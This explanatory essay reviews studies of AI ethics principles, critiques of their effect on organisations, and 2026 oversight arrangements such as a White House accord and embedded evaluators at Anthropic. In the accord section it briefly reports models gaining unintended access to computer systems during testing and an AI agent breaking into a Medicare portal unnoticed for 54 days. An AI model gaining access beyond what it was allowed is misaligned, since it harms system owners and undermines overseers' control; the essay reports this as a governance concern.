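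Guy and colleagues argue that grouping terms under broad headings exaggerates agreement, but counting the terms separately can hide it. An organisation that promises to prevent bias may want the same thing as one that promises fairness, yet Guy and colleagues could count them as supporting different principles.

The table compares the main counts. It includes Fjeld and colleagues' *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with figures reported by Corrêa and colleagues.

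| Study | Documents | Themes | Themes in more than half | Documents that mention privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | 5 | 56% |
| Hagendorff, 2020 version | 22 | 22 | 7 | 82% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | 8 | 97% |
| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | 11 | 5 | 64% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | 6 | More than half |
| Guy and colleagues | 80 | 31 | 11 | 70% |

The number of principles that most documents share ranges from five to 11, largely because researchers divided the principles differently. Privacy is easier to compare because all six studies treated it as a separate theme, but the share of documents that include it still ranges from 56% to 97%. Fjeld and colleagues, who found the highest share, chose prominent sets of principles, and an organisation that writes a full set is more likely to include privacy than one that writes about robots or employment.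 Privacy appears in more than half of the documents in every study despite their different methods, which is better evidence of a shared concern than any single count.

Other researchers chose their themes in advance. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, a 2025 paper on assessing whether AI is trustworthy, describes a study in which Attard-Frost and colleagues looked for four principles in 47 guidelines. This method can show how common those four principles are, but it cannot identify others.

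The most recent study looks at governments' plans instead of ethical principles. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national AI strategies and three regional ones. They separated each government's goals, its methods for reaching them and the values it intends to respect. Support for research appeared in 71 of the 74 national strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Governments differed much more on human rights, public involvement and values such as diversity and inclusion.

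Within Europe, the EU's strategy and those of its member states also agreed closely on regulation and the economy but diverged on human-centred values. Although these governments share a charter of fundamental rights, they agree less than a reader might expect from the label "AI principles of the EU".

### Words that match by accident

The fastest way to code documents is to search them for keywords by computer. Tidjon and Khomh did this with 100 sets of principles and found 521 occurrences. Their search pattern for safety was anything containing "safe", which would also match "safeguards". One of the African texts they list uses that word to refer to balancing AI's opportunities and risks.

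Ienca and Vayena read the documents in their sample but also used an automated search to compare regions. The search counted a theme as present if any of its codes appeared at least once. The codes for transparency include "communication" and "showing", so a sentence about communication networks could have counted as support for transparency.

Counting how often a word appears can also overstate emphasis, because a drafter who repeats a phrase in every article raises its count. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a doctoral dissertation (Du, 2025), reports that binding legislation accounts for 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in Chinese documents. That figure may reflect emphasis, repetition or both.

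Human coders can miss differences in meaning too. Corrêa and colleagues give an example, taken from Fjeld and colleagues, of two documents that would both receive a mark for privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards acknowledged that AI can gather more information about people than they have consented to give, but did not treat this as a violation of privacy. An Indian discussion paper from the same period called for the public to learn enough about data collection to give meaningful consent.

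### Whose documents researchers count

The samples lean heavily towards rich, English-speaking countries. The United States and the UK produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and none came from China, Africa or South America. The 2020 follow-up added three Chinese documents but none from Africa or South America. In Tidjon and Khomh's study, the United States accounts for 167 of the 521 keywords and China for 27.

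Language partly explains which documents these studies counted. Even Corrêa and colleagues, who had the widest sample, could use only documents available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. They could count a Chinese text only if it had been translated, and organisations are more likely to translate a text if they want foreigners to read it.

The Beijing principles were available in English, but they are not the best-known Chinese text among scholars in China. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* found 110 Chinese academic papers that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 40 mentioned the EU guidelines and 21 mentioned the Chinese government committee's governance principles. Researchers who selected documents by what Chinese scholars read would probably have chosen the committee's text.

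### Documents that borrow from one another

Counting also treats each document as a separate opinion, although many of them are related. AI4People drew on the Asilomar list, among others, and the EU experts drew on AI4People. Jobin and colleagues counted the Asilomar list, AI4People's framework and the EU guidelines as three documents. If all three support a principle, the two later groups may have taken it from the Asilomar list.

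Morley and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness. Floridi, who led AI4People, co-wrote the paper, and the EU text descends from AI4People's principles, so it was likely to fit them. The match with the Beijing text is more interesting, but Yi Zeng, who led the drafting in Beijing, had already been collecting foreign principles. His collection later became one of the two main sources for Corrêa and colleagues' 200 documents.

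Some organisations are counted more than once. Hagendorff's 22 documents include four annual reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and two editions of the IEEE text. He added one document for the 2020 version, the fourth AI Now report, which raised the total for fairness from 17 to 18 even though no new organisation had expressed a view.

An organisation that copies a principle has presumably read it and found it acceptable, so a high count of documents sharing a principle is still reasonable evidence of influence. It is much weaker evidence that people in different countries and professions reached the same conclusions about AI independently.

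## Whether published principles change what organisations do

Agreement between documents matters little if organisations ignore them. In 2019 Hagendorff asked whether AI ethics guidelines affect people's decisions, and his short answer was "No, most often not". Other sceptics have reached similar conclusions in different ways.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

AI4People and the EU experts took several of their principles from medical ethics. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford ethicist, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that they could not borrow the conditions that make such principles work for doctors. He identified four:

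- **Common aims.** A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover. An AI company may profit from a product that is bad for the people who use it.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have argued about good practice for centuries and have a tradition to judge each other by. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such tradition.
- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees and a stock of past cases to help staff turn a principle into a decision. Developers have few methods with a comparable record.
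- **Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A developer who ignores a principle can usually go on working.

Medical principles are no more precise than those for AI. "Respect autonomy" is about as vague an instruction for a surgeon as "be fair" is for a programmer. If Mittelstadt is right that doctors follow their principles because of the institutions around them, adding detail to a list of AI principles will not help much.

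Some of these institutions now exist for AI. Chinese developers must submit risky projects to an ethics committee, and the EU can fine companies under the AI Act. But both changes came through law, which fits Mittelstadt's view that principles are not enough on their own. His point about common aims still holds, because a rule can restrain a company without giving it the same aims as its users.

### Weak enforcement and strong incentives

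Hagendorff points to the weak penalties for breaking guidelines and the commercial pressure to release products quickly. Engineers seldom have the training to recognise an ethical problem or the standing to raise one. He thinks very general principles may make this worse by encouraging people to leave ethical responsibility to somebody else. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". O'Hara (2026) points out in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that the law does not require anyone to be ethical.

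Hagendorff gives the Partnership on AI as an example of how industry uses ethics to hold off new laws. Its members include Amazon, Facebook and Google, which can each cite their membership when somebody calls for regulation.

His evidence on results is weaker than his argument. He sees great progress on privacy, fairness and explainability, where engineers can look for technical fixes, and massive failure on goals such as diversity and sustainability. His example of the failure is that about 80% of professors at leading universities are men. That figure describes a whole field, so it cannot show whether organisations with guidelines did better or worse than those without them.

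Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes furthest. He calls AI principles meaningless because people dispute what they require, isolated because industry and education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them.

### What principles can do without enforcement

Defenders of guidelines accept that these criticisms fit some documents, but deny that they make all guidelines useless. A principle can guide a decision without dictating it. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A principle of fairness does not specify which statistical measure the hospital should use, but it gives the hospital a reason to ask how often the system underestimates the needs of older patients. A supplier that cannot answer may lose the sale.

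Guidelines are also fairly new, and their authors can improve them. By 2019, the EU experts had moved from broad principles to questions about particular systems. Munn recommends auditing as one alternative to guidelines, which is odd because both the EU experts and the Beijing academy called for auditing in theirs.

The other main reply, from Smuha, is that principles can prepare the ground for legislation. The AI Act is the best example, since its lawmakers named the EU experts' seven requirements and made parts of them binding. This is good evidence that principles are not useless, but the Commission might have proposed a similar law without the guidelines. And a principle that changes conduct only after it becomes law had no force before then.

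The two sides disagree partly because they set different tests. Munn wants principles to prevent harm, which they rarely do unaided. Defenders of principles set a much easier test, asking only that they contribute to something that prevents harm, such as a purchasing decision, an audit or a statute.

### An experiment with software developers

In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics affects individual decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and showed some of them the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. According to Hagendorff, the participants then responded to 11 scenarios about matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario between people who had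 seen the code and people who had not, among either students or professionals.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. If half of the professionals saw the code, each group had about 52 people. With groups that size, a standard test would have less than a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share choosing the more ethical option. A large effect is much less likely, because it would probably have shown up in at least one of the 11 scenarios.

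Hagendorff takes the result to mean that the effectiveness of guidelines is "almost zero", which is too strong a conclusion for organisations. The participants read a general code of computing ethics and answered questions about imaginary situations. A company that adopts principles can also train its staff, require a review before each release and give somebody the power to stop a project. Employees can cite the principles against their managers, as DeepMind's staff did in 2024. The experiment did not test any of these measures, but it does give good reason to doubt that sending engineers a list of principles is enough to change their behaviour.

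### Scoring companies against their promises

A more direct method is to compare what companies promised with what they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023 into a detailed rubric. They then scored each company on its publicly disclosed behaviour.

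The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five, which disclosed something, therefore averaged only about 54%.

A company that scored zero may have had excellent security and published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Outsiders cannot tell this from bad security, and Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments. The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may already have been doing what it promised. Finding out would require scores from before 2023 as well.

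Scoring companies only against their own promises can also favour those that promise little. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models avoids this by asking developers its own questions. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data, although the company had described the data as a mix of public information, material from partners, and contributions from users, trainers and researchers. A company can therefore score well on its commitments and still tell the public very little about subjects they do not cover.

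### Ethics washing and ethics shopping

A low score could mean that a company tried and failed, or that it was ethics washing and never meant to change its conduct. Ethics shopping is choosing whichever set of principles already fits what the organisation does. A company that sells face recognition to the police could cite the OECD principles, which do not mention such systems, and ignore the EU guidelines, which list tracking individuals as a critical concern.

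A bank that works hard to remove bias from its lending model may still fail, because some definitions of fairness conflict. Poor results alone therefore cannot show whether an organisation was ethics washing or sincerely tried and failed. Its actions before and after the failure are more useful evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests sincere failure | Suggests ethics washing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | Somebody had the time, budget and authority to act | Nobody had the job |
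| Cost | The company delayed a product or gave up a sale | The principles never affected a decision |
| Response to a breach | It investigated, told those affected and changed its practice | It hid the breach or rewrote the principle |
| Lobbying | It supported rules that would make its promises binding | It cited its promises as a reason to have no rules |

None of these is conclusive. A company can oppose a badly drafted bill in good faith, or rewrite a principle because the old one was unworkable. Google left the Pentagon's drone contest after an ethics review, which counts in its favour, but it had dropped its pledge on weapons the year before.

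Motives are also often mixed. Hagendorff treats Google's withdrawal from Project Maven as an exception to purely commercial behaviour, but adds that Google's fear for its reputation could also explain it. For someone worried about drones, the motive matters less than whether the company would do the same without protests, which outsiders can learn only if they have information from inside the company.

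### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is partly an attempt to provide such checks. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026, although some reports name Elon Musk's xAI instead of SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

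*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page text. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them. The controls should cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways, which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported during testing.

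The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. The commitments below come from the White House statement, as reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company has announced one |
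| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's identity, if the company discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls | Only what the company publishes |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord | Whether they met, if the company reports it |

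The accord's requirements are much more definite than anything the five documents require of a company. "AI systems should be safe" has no deadline, whereas a requirement to have an auditor in place on 31 December is clearly met or missed. The accord also separates the people who build the controls from those who check them, which few lists of principles do.

The accord is less definite about what the auditors will do. Stan points out that it sets no date for them to finish. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts on time may have little to audit against. The accord's controls are also limited to safety and security, so a company could pass every audit with a model that discriminates against job applicants.

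The agreement would probably have made some difference to the Medicare portal breach, because an internal team looking for unintended access might have found it in less than 54 days. But the reported terms do not require anyone to tell a system's owner that an AI agent has broken into it, and Services Australia needed that notice most.

### Evaluators inside companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Outside testers usually examine a model for a limited time before release, as they have done for OpenAI since GPT-4. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

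In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a reviewer with deep access can add. METR read a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A reader could hardly have made that judgement from the public report alone. METR could also tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

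Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's access, and METR's right to publish addresses part of his criticism. His point about revocation still applies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks have no power to remove their supervisors.

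Money creates a similar problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Even an evaluator that takes no fees may depend on people in the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 38% of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue came from donations by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor control over its findings.

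There are also no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, as Anthropic concedes. Without them, readers will find it hard to compare a favourable report on one company with a critical report on another. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

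All of these arrangements are still voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the companies choose their auditors and can withdraw from the agreement. If an auditor finds in 2027 that a company's controls do not work, the board committee is supposed to have them fixed. If the committee does nothing, the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government any new power to act.
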